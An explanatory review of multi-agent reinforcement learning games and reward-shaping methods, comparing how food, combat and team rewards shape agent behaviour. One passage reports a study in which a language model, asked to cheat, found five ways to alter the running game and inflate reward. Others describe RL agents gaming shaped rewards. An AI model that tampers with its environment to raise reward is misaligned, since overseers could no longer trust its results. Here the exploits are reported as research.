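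*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* gives a count of survivors for its similar game, Survivor. Each match has 160 pieces of food and lasts 200 steps. An agent gains 5 points for eating a piece, loses 1 for dying and loses 0.1 for attacking another agent, but gains 1 if it attacks as part of a group.

| | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
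| Agents at the start | 230 | 630 |
| Food per agent | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Survivors, on average | 227 | 490 |
| Share that died | 1% | 22% |
| Food left at the end | none | none |

The smaller population (225 agents, according to the accompanying text) gathered food peacefully, while in the larger one, agents far from the food attacked others.

Scarcity is a plausible explanation, but the experiment changed more than the amount of food per agent. With 630 agents, many start further from the food, and each is more likely to have others nearby to form a group with. Since group attacks earn a point, crowding alone could have made fighting more rewarding. Keeping 630 agents and adding food would separate these effects.

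The rewards also cast doubt on whether the agents were peaceful. All the food together is worth 800 points, but *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* gives an average reward of 946 for the smaller population. That can't be an average per agent, and it is too high even as a total for the whole population unless the agents also earned points from something else. The only other positive reward listed is for group attacks. Either the list is incomplete, or the agents described as peaceful were hitting each other without killing, which the high number of survivors doesn't rule out.

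### A game where attacking pays more than eating

Jiang, Dun and colleagues designed a harder test called "jungle" in *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Twenty agents share a map with 12 stationary pieces of food. An agent earns 1 point for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, while the victim loses 4. An agent that attacks an empty square loses 0.01 points. Jiang and colleagues described the game as a moral dilemma and wanted to know whether agents could learn to share the food instead of attacking each other.

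Under Leibo and colleagues' conditions, a single step can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents stand next to each other, and each can also reach food. If both eat, each earns 1, so R = 1. If both attack, each earns 2 and loses 4, so P = −2. If only one attacks, the attacker earns 2 and the other earns 1 but loses 4, so T = 2 and S = −3. These rewards meet all the conditions and give the agents both motives for defecting.

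Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, DGN, lets each agent combine what it sees with information from its three nearest neighbours. Those neighbours have already combined information from theirs, so the agent learns something about a wider area. The researchers compared DGN with MFQ, independent Q-learning and CommNet, an algorithm in which all agents communicate with each other. After 2,000 training matches, they tested the agents in 30 matches of 120 steps each.

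| Algorithm | Mean reward | Attacks between agents |
|---|---|---|
| DGN | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| CommNet | 0.30 | 5.44 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.24 | 7.35 |

According to Jiang and colleagues, DGN agents also attacked about half as often as MFQ agents, which puts the MFQ attack count at a little over 2. They don't say whether the counts are per match or per agent, so the ratios are more informative than the counts. Independent Q-learners attacked more than six times as often as DGN agents. Jiang and colleagues observed that DGN agents usually went for food close to them and divided it sensibly among nearby agents, while the independent learners and CommNet agents made sneak attacks, fought fiercely and hesitated.

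The same study includes a battle without food, in which 20 agents face 12 stronger enemies and earn 5 points for each attack on one. Independent Q-learners, which attacked most in the game where the designers wanted peace, were among the most passive in this one. They ended up in a corner, reacting passively to attacks, and made about two kills for 74 deaths. DGN agents made 220 kills for 97 deaths.

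This is hard to reconcile with explanations of Battle-Gathering that treat "going for food" as a fixed tendency of an algorithm. It also shows that agents can fail to fight even when there is no food to distract them. Jiang and colleagues saw independent learners and CommNet agents huddle together early in training, which protected most of them and brought fairly high rewards. But enemies could still attack the agents at the edge of the group. The agents learned from these attacks to be even more passive, and their rewards fell.

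Later researchers don't always count attacks. *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2020) reuses jungle with the same numbers of agents and food and also mentions the moral dilemma, but it compares algorithms by average reward. Average reward is a better measure of peaceful gathering here than in Battle-Gathering, because every attack lowers the agents' combined reward by 2. Even so, agents that share the food well can earn the same average reward as agents that eat a lot and also fight.

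### When peaceful gathering ruins the food supply

Peace isn't always the best outcome, even when apples are the only source of reward. In the Commons Game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. If agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there until the next match. Agents can tag each other, which removes the tagged agent for 25 steps but has no direct effect on anyone's reward.

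An individual agent's return is a poor measure of how the whole group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues measured four properties of the group. Efficiency is the total reward that all the agents collect per step. Equality is highest, at 1, when every agent earns the same. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is low if they eat everything early. Peace is the average number of agents that are in play rather than tagged out.

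Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 matches, agents got better at finding apples and learned not to bother with tagging, so peace rose. Then they became so good at gathering that the apples couldn't recover. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per match as when they acted at random. From about match 1,500, agents began tagging each other to get at the few apples left, and later did so even when apples were less scarce. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly exceeded their original levels.

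Tagging helped because it kept some agents out of play, so fewer were eating at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. But when only one of 12 agents could tag, that agent drove the others out of part of the map, harvested the area sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The other 11 generally used up the apples on the rest of the map.

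In this game, the good outcome is that agents limit how much they eat, which a count of attacks doesn't measure. Agents were still largely peaceful during the collapse and fought more during the recovery. A designer who penalised tagging to encourage cooperation could have made the whole group worse off.

### Games where agents need both food and combat

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a world in which food and fighting both serve survival. An agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive and nothing directly for eating or killing. It begins with 32 units each of food and water and uses one of each per step. When either runs out, the agent starts to lose health. Agents find food in forest squares, which soon run out and regrow slowly, and water at the edges of lakes.

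Agents can also take supplies from each other. Each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. The strongest attack does 10 points of damage, which kills a healthy agent at once and yields as much food as two forest squares. It works only at close range, where the target can do the same if it strikes first. Weaker attacks work from further away, and one freezes the victim for two steps, so the attacker can escape and go back to foraging.

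As populations grew, agents explored more of the map to avoid competition. When Suarez and colleagues trained several separate groups together, the groups tended to settle in different areas. Avoiding rivals made sense because meeting one risked death.

But an agent also has to cope with rivals it can't avoid. Suarez and colleagues put groups trained with combat into the same world as groups trained only to forage, with combat switched on. Every group trained with combat easily outperformed every group trained without it. This is some of the clearest evidence from these games that good foragers can lose to opponents that fight. It doesn't show that food distracted the foragers from learning to fight, because their attacks had no effect during training, so they had no chance to learn.

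The Adversarial Battle game in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is closer to Battle-Gathering. Two equal teams compete for resources that reappear elsewhere once collected. When an agent collects a resource, its whole team is rewarded. A team also earns a reward when more than two of its agents surround and kill a rival, and the victim's whole team is penalised. Unlike the individual rewards in MAgent, these team rewards give an agent a reason to help with a kill even if another agent completes it.

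Long and colleagues compared their method, EPC, with MADDPG, a standard method that trains each agent using information about all the others. EPC trains several small teams, combines them into larger ones, and keeps those that adapt best to the larger game. EPC agents started far apart but quickly gathered into a group for protection. MADDPG agents stayed where they were and rarely collected resources or killed other agents, so a preference for food explains little of their passivity.

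Long and colleagues judged the teams by the reward they earned against EPC opponents, with no separate rule for who won. A team that collected resources and never fought would count as successful if it earned enough. For another of their games, in which sheep eat grass and try to avoid wolves, they also reported the amount of grass eaten and the share of sheep that survived. They did not report comparable figures for gathering or survival in Battle-Gathering.

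### The same behaviour in different games

| Game | What earns reward | How researchers judge success | What they hoped for | What agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | apples | apples collected; how often agents attack | no target, but they count peace as cooperation | peace with plentiful apples, attacks when apples were scarce |
| MAgent's Gather | food | no formal test | no stated preference | rushing to food, then fighting at close range |
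| Survivor | food; attacking in a group | survivors and reward | survival by eating | few deaths among 230 agents, many among 630 |
| Jungle | food; attacking, which earns more | reward and number of attacks | sharing | mostly sharing with DGN, more attacks with the others |
| Commons Game | apples | total reward, equality, sustainability and peace | sustainable harvesting | overharvesting, then recovery through tagging |
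| Neural MMO | staying alive | length of life | skilful survival by any means | spreading out, and fighting when combat was on |
| Adversarial Battle | resources and group kills | team reward | teamwork | grouping together with EPC, passivity with MADDPG |
| Battle-Gathering | food and combat | matches won, mainly by survivors | winning | gathering in all the stronger-scoring teams, some of which reportedly lost |

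An agent could follow the same rule in both jungle and Battle-Gathering, passing a weakened rival to eat the nearest food. In jungle, this is cooperation, the outcome the designers want. The agent takes 1 point when it could have had 2, and the rival avoids losing 4. In Battle-Gathering with the 2021 rewards, the agent takes 80 points when it could have had about 5, but it gives up the outcome the designers want by leaving alive a rival that may decide the match.

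When apples are plentiful in Gathering, an agent gains nothing by attacking. Its peaceful behaviour does no harm, but it isn't evidence that the agent would share if sharing meant less reward. To find that out, researchers have to test the agent where attacking would earn it more reward, as Leibo and colleagues did by making apples scarce.

This also limits what designers can reuse from one kind of game in another. More food, heavier discounting and smaller networks would tend to make agents in Gathering more peaceful. In Battle-Gathering, the same changes could produce teams that fight even less and lose more often. A high peace score would therefore be a good result in jungle, but a bad sign in Battle-Gathering if the team was losing.

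### Policies written by language models

Language models can now also play these games by writing a program that controls the agents. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write such programs for a ten-player version of Gathering. Each model wrote a first version, received the results, and revised its program three times. In one condition, the results included only the average reward per agent. In the other, they also included scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both, the model was instructed to maximise reward.

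| Program | Apples collected per step, all agents |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.77 |
| Hand-written rule: go to the nearest apple, never fire | 1.29 |
| Claude, first attempt | 1.85 |
| Claude, revised with reward only | 3.47 |
| Claude, revised with all the scores | 3.53 |
| Gemini, first attempt | 3.71 |
| Gemini, revised with reward only | 4.58 |
| Gemini, revised with all the scores | 4.59 |

The hand-written rule is completely peaceful but does badly, probably because several agents often head for the same apple. Some of the models' programs solved this by dividing up the map. In an example written with all the scores, each agent takes the squares it can reach before anyone else, recalculates this area as the agents move, and never fires. When its area has no apples left, it waits where one will grow back.

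One program written with reward feedback alone also divides the map into fixed strips, but adds instructions for combat. Agents fire when they can remove a rival, chase wounded rivals and run away when they are one hit from removal. Gallego argues that this combat wastes time that agents could spend collecting apples. This makes sense because all ten agents run the same program, and one agent's gain from a removal comes at another's expense. But the average scores hardly differ between the two conditions, so they don't show that combat reduced the scores much. Gemini's programs also had little room to improve. The map has about 120 places where apples grow, and each takes 25 steps to produce a new apple, so agents can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's programs reached about 96% of that with either kind of feedback.

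The extra scores made more difference in Cleanup. In this game, apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, and an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. Everyone benefits from a clean river, so each agent does better if others clean it. Gemini's programs scored 2.75 with the extra scores and 1.79 with reward alone, while Claude's scored 1.37 and 1.14. Each figure comes from only three independent runs, and Gemini's results varied widely in both conditions.

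Gallego's explanation is that very different mistakes can produce the same reward. If too few agents clean, the apples stop growing. If too many clean, the losses from cleaning outweigh the benefit. The average reward may be equally low in both cases, but the first mistake lowers sustainability and the second lowers equality, so the model can use the extra scores to see which way to change its program. One program written with all the scores sent more agents to clean as pollution rose, while one written with reward alone allowed only four of the ten agents ever to clean. In Battle-Gathering, too, very different mistakes can produce the same reward total.

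Extra scores do not protect against a program that interferes with the game itself. In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. The programs could alter the running game as well as read it, so a cheating agent could move itself directly onto apples, keep rivals out of play indefinitely or make new apples appear. In Cleanup, such attacks raised the cheating agent's reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social scores. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary experiments, where nobody had asked for it.

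The ordinary experiments are also a weak test of whether a model would cooperate in a social dilemma. The model writes its program with the information that all ten agents will run it, so it effectively chooses for all of them at once. The payoffs T and S arise only when one player defects and another cooperates, and identical programs have little opportunity to do this. The model mainly has to find a plan that works well when everyone follows it. A program that never fires might do much worse against one that attacks, as can happen to a team trained only in self-play.

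*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that tested agents with unfamiliar partners in four games, including a version of Cleanup. The organisers placed each team's agents among others they hadn't encountered in training, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. One of the organisers' agents for Cleanup cleaned only when others did, so an entry had to cooperate without being too easy to exploit. In the final round, which used 51 hidden tests, 8 of 23 teams beat the best existing baseline. The successful entries included hand-written rules as well as learned policies.

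## Reward designs that tie learning to winning

If rewards for food draw teams away from fighting, one remedy is to reward only winning, but such a sparse reward gives untrained teams little to learn from. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use intermediate rewards early in training without letting them determine what the trained team does.

### Rewarding only the result

A designer could drop every reward for eating, hitting and killing, and give each agent +1 if its team wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a draw. In the invented ten-a-side match, these rewards would make fighting the better choice whatever the other team did.

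Agents that die during the match must also receive the reward for its final result, or they have no reason to risk their lives for the team. If teams finish with equal numbers of survivors, the match must count as a draw, because a tie-break based on food would reward gathering again.

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) measured how much such a sparse reward hinders learning in μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which units harvest resources, construct buildings, produce soldiers and fight. In the hardest task, the agent had to beat an opponent that acted mostly at random. A score of 1 meant it always won, and −1 meant it always lost. Agents that learned only from the result averaged −0.07 over ten training runs. In an easier task, agents earned points only for producing combat units, one point per unit. They averaged 0.00, because producing a unit requires harvesting resources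 and building a barracks first, and agents acting at random almost never did all of this.

Sparse rewards work better when agents reach them often in ordinary play. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of simulated drones to race through gates. A drone got 10 points for passing a gate while ahead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for sharp turns. The usual alternative is a dense reward, given at almost every step, for getting closer to the next gate.

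The drones trained by racing won an average of 91% of their simulated races against three other types, on two tracks that each had versions with and without obstacles. Without obstacles, they beat drones trained alone on the dense reward in all 50 races on one track and 42 of 50 on the other. The dense reward failed completely on the tracks with obstacles, where a drone had to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. In Battle-Gathering, a reward for approaching enemies could similarly discourage agents from retreating to join their teammates.

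The rival was essential, however. Drones trained alone on the sparse reward were slower on the obstacle-free tracks than drones trained on the dense one, taking 5.29 seconds a lap compared with 4.76 on one track and 6.42 compared with 5.68 on the other. Even the sparse reward came at every gate, whereas a Battle-Gathering team might wait 500 steps for a result.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

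F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. An agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over a match that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. What remains is

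γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the match, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and not on the policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same. The shaped and unshaped rewards are also not hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because they rank all policies identically.

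In Battle-Gathering, the potential Φ could be the team's lead in survivors. With γ = 1, the team would gain a point for each kill and lose one for each death. A team that finished six agents ahead would lose 6 points at the end, when the potential returns to zero, leaving only its reward for winning.

The temporary points are still useful because they arrive right after the kill. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended an earlier proof that a Q-learner with this kind of shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose Q-values start at Φ(s) instead of zero. In effect, the designer gives the agents a first guess about which situations are good, and they correct it as they learn.

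A plain food bonus is not potential-based. In the ten-a-side match, a gathering team keeps all the points it earns for food and a fighting team earns none, whereas a potential-based bonus would give both teams the same total. To make the food reward potential-based, the designer would have to take back 80 points for every meal by the end of the match.

Bonuses that are never taken back also explain a well-known failure with a simulated bicycle. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that should ride to a goal but also earns a bonus for staying balanced. The agent may ride in circles forever, collecting the bonus. With γ = 1, a potential-based bonus would add up to zero over each complete circle, because the agent returns to the same state.

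#### What changes with several agents

When several agents learn, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. The same cancellation applies as before, so if the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the return from each of an agent's policies by the same amount. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the same result for games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss, such as Battle-Gathering.

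But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small game for two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 9 points, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 points if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose different ones. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

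| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, worth 10, in 72% of runs |
| Potential that favours matching actions | The best outcome in every run |
| Potential that favours mismatched actions | The safe branch, worth 9 |
| Plain bonus for reaching the mismatched outcome | The mismatched outcome, worth −10 |

The misleading potential probably led the agents to try mismatched actions and learn that the risky branch was bad. They still reached an equilibrium of the original game, whereas the plain bonus created a new equilibrium. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the plain bonus for the mismatched outcome was 30 and the potential was 15. A plain bonus of 15 would not have made mismatching the most rewarding outcome. But the proof covers potentials of any size.

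Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If a designer adds a potential based on survivors to the 2021 Battle-Gathering rewards, a meal still earns 80 points and gathering remains the better choice wherever it was before. The designer needs to add the potential to a reward for winning. Even then, the discount factor must be high enough for a distant win to matter. With γ = 0.995, a win 500 steps away keeps about 8% of its value, but with γ = 0.95 it keeps almost none.

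### Fading out the shaped reward

Another solution is to give shaped rewards only at the start of training. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies, some humanoid and some four-legged, in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The reward at each step was

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

Here sₜ is a dense reward for basic skills such as standing, and R is the reward for the result, which the agent receives only on the last step. The weight αₜ fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training (1,000 for penalty kicks). Halfway through this decline, an agent received half the usual reward for standing and half the reward for winning. The dense reward typically lasted for only 10–15% of training.

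Bansal and colleagues found that agents couldn't learn without the dense reward at the start. But agents that kept it throughout training, alongside the reward for winning, clearly lost to agents whose dense reward had faded. Some of the agents that kept it had learned to pursue one part of it, such as sumo wrestlers that just stood up and moved to the middle of the ring, and goalkeepers that learned to stand but not to defend. This is some of the most direct evidence that a permanent dense reward can produce worse competitors, because the two groups differed in how long they received it.

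The method is still in use. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trains fighting agents while evolving their bodies, uses almost the same formula to move from dense rewards to rewards for winning and losing.

Fading the food reward in Battle-Gathering could fail because agents don't need to eat in order to fight, whereas sumo wrestlers do need to stand in order to wrestle. If both teams in self-play have already settled on gathering when the food reward disappears, every match may end in a draw, and the reward for winning will give them nothing to learn from. It would be safer to give no reward for food, and to fade the rewards for hits and kills only after the teams have learned to fight.

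Another safeguard is to penalize draws as heavily as losses. In Bansal and colleagues' sumo game, the winner got 1,000 points and the loser got −1,000, but both wrestlers got −1,000 for a draw. Under a similar rule, two Battle-Gathering teams that never fought would both receive the penalty for losing. However, a team that was behind would gain nothing by fighting back to a draw.

The choice of training opponents matters too. Humanoid wrestlers that always trained against their opponent's latest version won only 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that trained against versions picked at random from the more recent half of their opponent's history won 63%. For the four-legged wrestlers, picking from all past versions worked best. A Battle-Gathering team could likewise train against a mix of opponents that includes some good fighters, so that it would lose if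 it only collected food.

### Action guidance

Huang and Ontañón's action guidance trains two agents at once, whereas fading changes the reward that a single agent learns from. The main agent learns only from the true objective, and a helper learns from shaped rewards. At first, the helper chooses 95% of the actions, so the main agent experiences successes it would rarely have found alone. The helper's share then falls until the main agent chooses every action.

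Both agents learn from the same games. Because the helper chose most of the actions, the update weights each action by the main agent's probability of choosing it divided by the probability under the policy that chose it. If the helper chose an action it had a 50% chance of taking, and the main agent had only a 10% chance of taking it, the weight is 0.2. The algorithm also limits the effect of these weights on an update, since very large weights would make learning unstable.

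The shaped reward in μRTS had much the same weakness as the one in Battle-Gathering. In the task of beating the random opponent, the helper earned 5 points for winning, 1 for harvesting a resource and 1 for bringing it back to base, so three round trips earned 6 points, more than a win. Producing a combat unit earned 7, and each valid attack earned 1.

Huang and Ontañón tried several timetables for reducing the helper's share. They also tested a change that skipped updates from batches of experience containing no reward. These are the averages over ten training runs:

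| Training method | Combat units produced | Score against the random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| True objective only | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, slow handover | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, slow handover, skipping empty batches | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Guidance, helper keeps half the actions | 9.67 | 0.40 |
| Guidance, helper keeps half, skipping empty batches | 9.36 | 0.30 |
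| Guidance, fast handover | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Guidance, fast handover, skipping empty batches | 9.48 | −0.05 |

The best version did much better against the random opponent than both simpler methods, though its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35. In an example match, an agent trained on the shaped reward had built up its base and army but still hadn't won after 6,000 time steps, while a guided agent was about to win after 440.

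The task of producing combat units closely resembles eating before fighting. Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before they started producing units, probably because the reward for harvesting was the easiest to find. The guided agents, trained with a fast handover and with empty batches skipped, learned to harvest and produce units at the same time. In the example matches, the guided agent had three units after 890 time steps, and the agent trained on the shaped reward had three after 1,410. Having units early would matter against an opponent that attacked.

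The slow handover that worked best against the random opponent also left agents with the habit of harvesting everything first. More guidance helps the main agent find the true reward but also passes on more of the helper's habits. A helper that had learned to gather in Battle-Gathering would probably pass on the wrong habits, and the main agent might never see a win that came from fighting. A team trained in Multibattle, the version without food, would be a better helper. Huang and Ontañón also tested their agents only against a weak scripted opponent, so their results don't show how well the method works when the opponent is learning too.

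### Subtracting the opponents' reward

OpenAI Five was a system that learned to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its players received rewards for winning and for events such as gaining gold or destroying buildings. The designers subtracted the average reward of the five opponents from each player's reward. This made every gain for one team a loss for the other, so the two teams couldn't both raise their rewards by leaving each other alone.

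The result of applying this to the ten-a-side Battle-Gathering match, with Red gathering and Blue fighting, is as follows:

| | Red gathers | Blue fights |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | 12 | 0 |
| Kills | 0 | 6 |
| Survivors | 4 | 10 |
| Original return | 960 | 36 |
| Return after subtraction | +924 | −924 |
| Result | loses | wins |

Red still gets far more reward for losing than Blue gets for winning. If Blue had gathered too, subtraction would have removed the reward both teams would have earned from peaceful gathering, leaving each with 0 instead of 800. But subtraction doesn't make fighting the better choice, because Blue would still do better with 0 than with −924. Two peaceful teams still have a reason to compete for food. If Red eats 11 meals and Blue eats 9, Red gets +160 and Blue gets −160.

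Subtraction does give agents a new reason to attack. Stopping a rival from eating a meal is now worth as much as eating one, so killing a rival that would have eaten once more is worth 86 points instead of 6. But this is rarely enough for a team that fights and never eats. Even with six kills, it would have to prevent all of the other team's meals to do better than in a peaceful match where the teams share the food equally. A team could do well by killing a few rivals early and then eating most of the food, but it would still be aiming to eat more than the other team.

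The method works much better for combat, because a team's own deaths now count against it. In the earlier example, the reckless team, with ten kills and twelve deaths, would get about −12, and the cautious team, with eight kills and no deaths, would get about +48. If the designer also removes the food reward, a team's total is roughly 6 times its lead in agents, which matches the win condition. In the match above, Blue would get +36 and Red −36.

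Gold in Dota 2 differs from food in Battle-Gathering because players can spend it on equipment that helps them win. OpenAI Five's success is therefore not evidence that subtraction can make a bonus harmless when the bonus is irrelevant to winning. The system also combined many techniques with an enormous amount of training, so its victories are weak evidence about the effect of subtraction alone.

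In *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025) avoid the problem by basing the reward on the outcome. In their battlefield game, 100 Blue agents try to reach target squares while 100 Red agents try to stop them. Blue's reward at each step is the share of its agents on the targets, and Red's is the negative of that number, so neither team can earn anything from a side activity such as eating.

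The researchers trained Blue and Red teams with five algorithms and tested every combination. The researchers' own algorithm produced the best Blue team against each type of Red team, with scores between 76 and 86. In a larger version of the game, Blue learned to feint towards one target and then switch to another, although no reward encouraged feints. The study compares algorithms, not reward functions, so it doesn't show that the same teams would have played worse with shaped rewards.

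### Choosing rewards by their results

The methods so far require a designer to decide how much each event is worth. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) used match results to set these values in *Human-level Performance in 3D Multiplayer Games with Population-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 30 agents together on capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent had its own set of rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and learned to collect them through ordinary reinforcement learning. A slower process compared how often the agents won, replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, including their reward values, and then made small random changes to the copies. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

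In Battle-Gathering, such a process could lower the reward for food without anyone working out the right value. In the ten-a-side match, with 6 points for each kill, a team facing gatherers does better by fighting than by gathering if a meal is worth less than 3.6 points. If a meal is worth less than 2.5 points, fighting is also the better choice against a team that fights. A team with a low enough food reward would learn to fight, beat the gatherers and pass on its reward values.

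Lowering the food reward from 80 to below 3.6 could be difficult. If each change cut it by a fifth, a team would need 14 cuts in a row. Until then the team would keep gathering and win no more often than before, so match results wouldn't favour the lower values. Starting the population with widely different rewards would help. The process also selects for whatever counts as a win, so if food broke ties, a population of peaceful teams would become better at gathering. Training 30 agents also takes far more compute than training one.

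A researcher can compare a small number of candidate rewards by hand. Ševčík (2026), in *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested seven in an extended version of Knights, Archers, Zombies. Two knights and two archers face increasingly tough waves of scripted enemies, some with shields that only knights can break. Ševčík trained five teams with each reward and measured how many steps each team lasted, up to 900.

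| Reward | Difference from ordinary kill rewards | Limited vision | Full vision | Limited vision, archers can break shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Bonus for living teammates, penalty when one dies | 701 | 584 | 573 |
| Shared | Half of each kill reward goes to all agents attacking at the time | 609 | 666 | 668 |
| Coalition | Extra reward for allies near the killer | 583 | 539 | 634 |
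| Baseline | None | 556 | 502 | 572 |
| Egalitarian | Penalty for unequal experience points | 553 | 478 | 552 |
| "Zero-sum" | Killer gains at its teammates' expense | 534 | 432 | 540 |
| Territorial | Bonus for kills in the agent's own half | 432 | 474 | 525 |

With limited vision and the normal shield rule, the survival reward worked best, and its five teams differed very little. It was also the closest to what Ševčík was measuring. But the shared reward worked best when agents could see the whole map or when archers could break shields. Reward values that work well in one version of a game may therefore need retuning after even a small rule change.

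The "zero-sum" reward in this study subtracts a teammate's reward, which gives an agent a reason not to help. OpenAI Five subtracts the opponent's reward instead, so a team has a reason to beat its rivals. Teams with this study's reward lasted slightly less time than the baseline teams in all three conditions.

### Reporting wins, return, meals and kills

Comparing these designs in Battle-Gathering would require separate measurements of at least match results, return, meals and kills. Counting the agents lost would also be useful. Any overall rating should depend only on match results, unlike the 2023 "ELO" scores, which consist mostly of reward.

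Results should include draws and cover each pair of teams separately. In Pasumarti and colleagues' real-world races, their drones beat drones trained alone on the dense reward in direct races, but the two had the same average win rate. Pasumarti and colleagues' drones drew all three races against the weakest type, whose erratic flying caused them to crash, and this lowered their average. In Battle-Gathering, a single average could similarly hide that a gathering team beats other gatherers but loses to every team that attacks.

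Ševčík points out that average rewards are not comparable across his seven designs, because each defines reward differently. A team that earns 80 points per meal will naturally have a higher average reward than one that earns 2. To compare teams, researchers can calculate every team's return under one common set of rewards as well as under its own. They should also report the discounted return.

Counts of meals and kills help explain a result, but they don't measure success in themselves. Ševčík recorded 12 features of his teams' behaviour, including how often agents attacked the same enemy together. Across all the teams, those that did this more often tended to last less long (a correlation of −0.80), even though it sounds like good teamwork. Among teams trained on the same reward, the correlation was only −0.12, so the feature mostly distinguished one reward design from another and was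 little help in predicting which teams would do well under a given design. Knight survival was a much better guide, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90.

For a Battle-Gathering team that loses most of its matches, the measurements could point to different problems:

| Return, compared with the winners | Meals | Kills | Possible explanation | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Many | Few | Food has drawn the team away from fighting | Retrain with no reward for food |
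| Higher | Many | Many | The team fights but loses too many agents | Subtract the rivals' combat reward |
| Lower | Many | Few | The team has learned to eat but not to fight | Train for longer with more exploration |
| Lower | Few | Few | The team has learned neither skill well | Check whether it can learn either one separately |

Each test needs several new training runs, and the retrained teams should face the same opponents as before.
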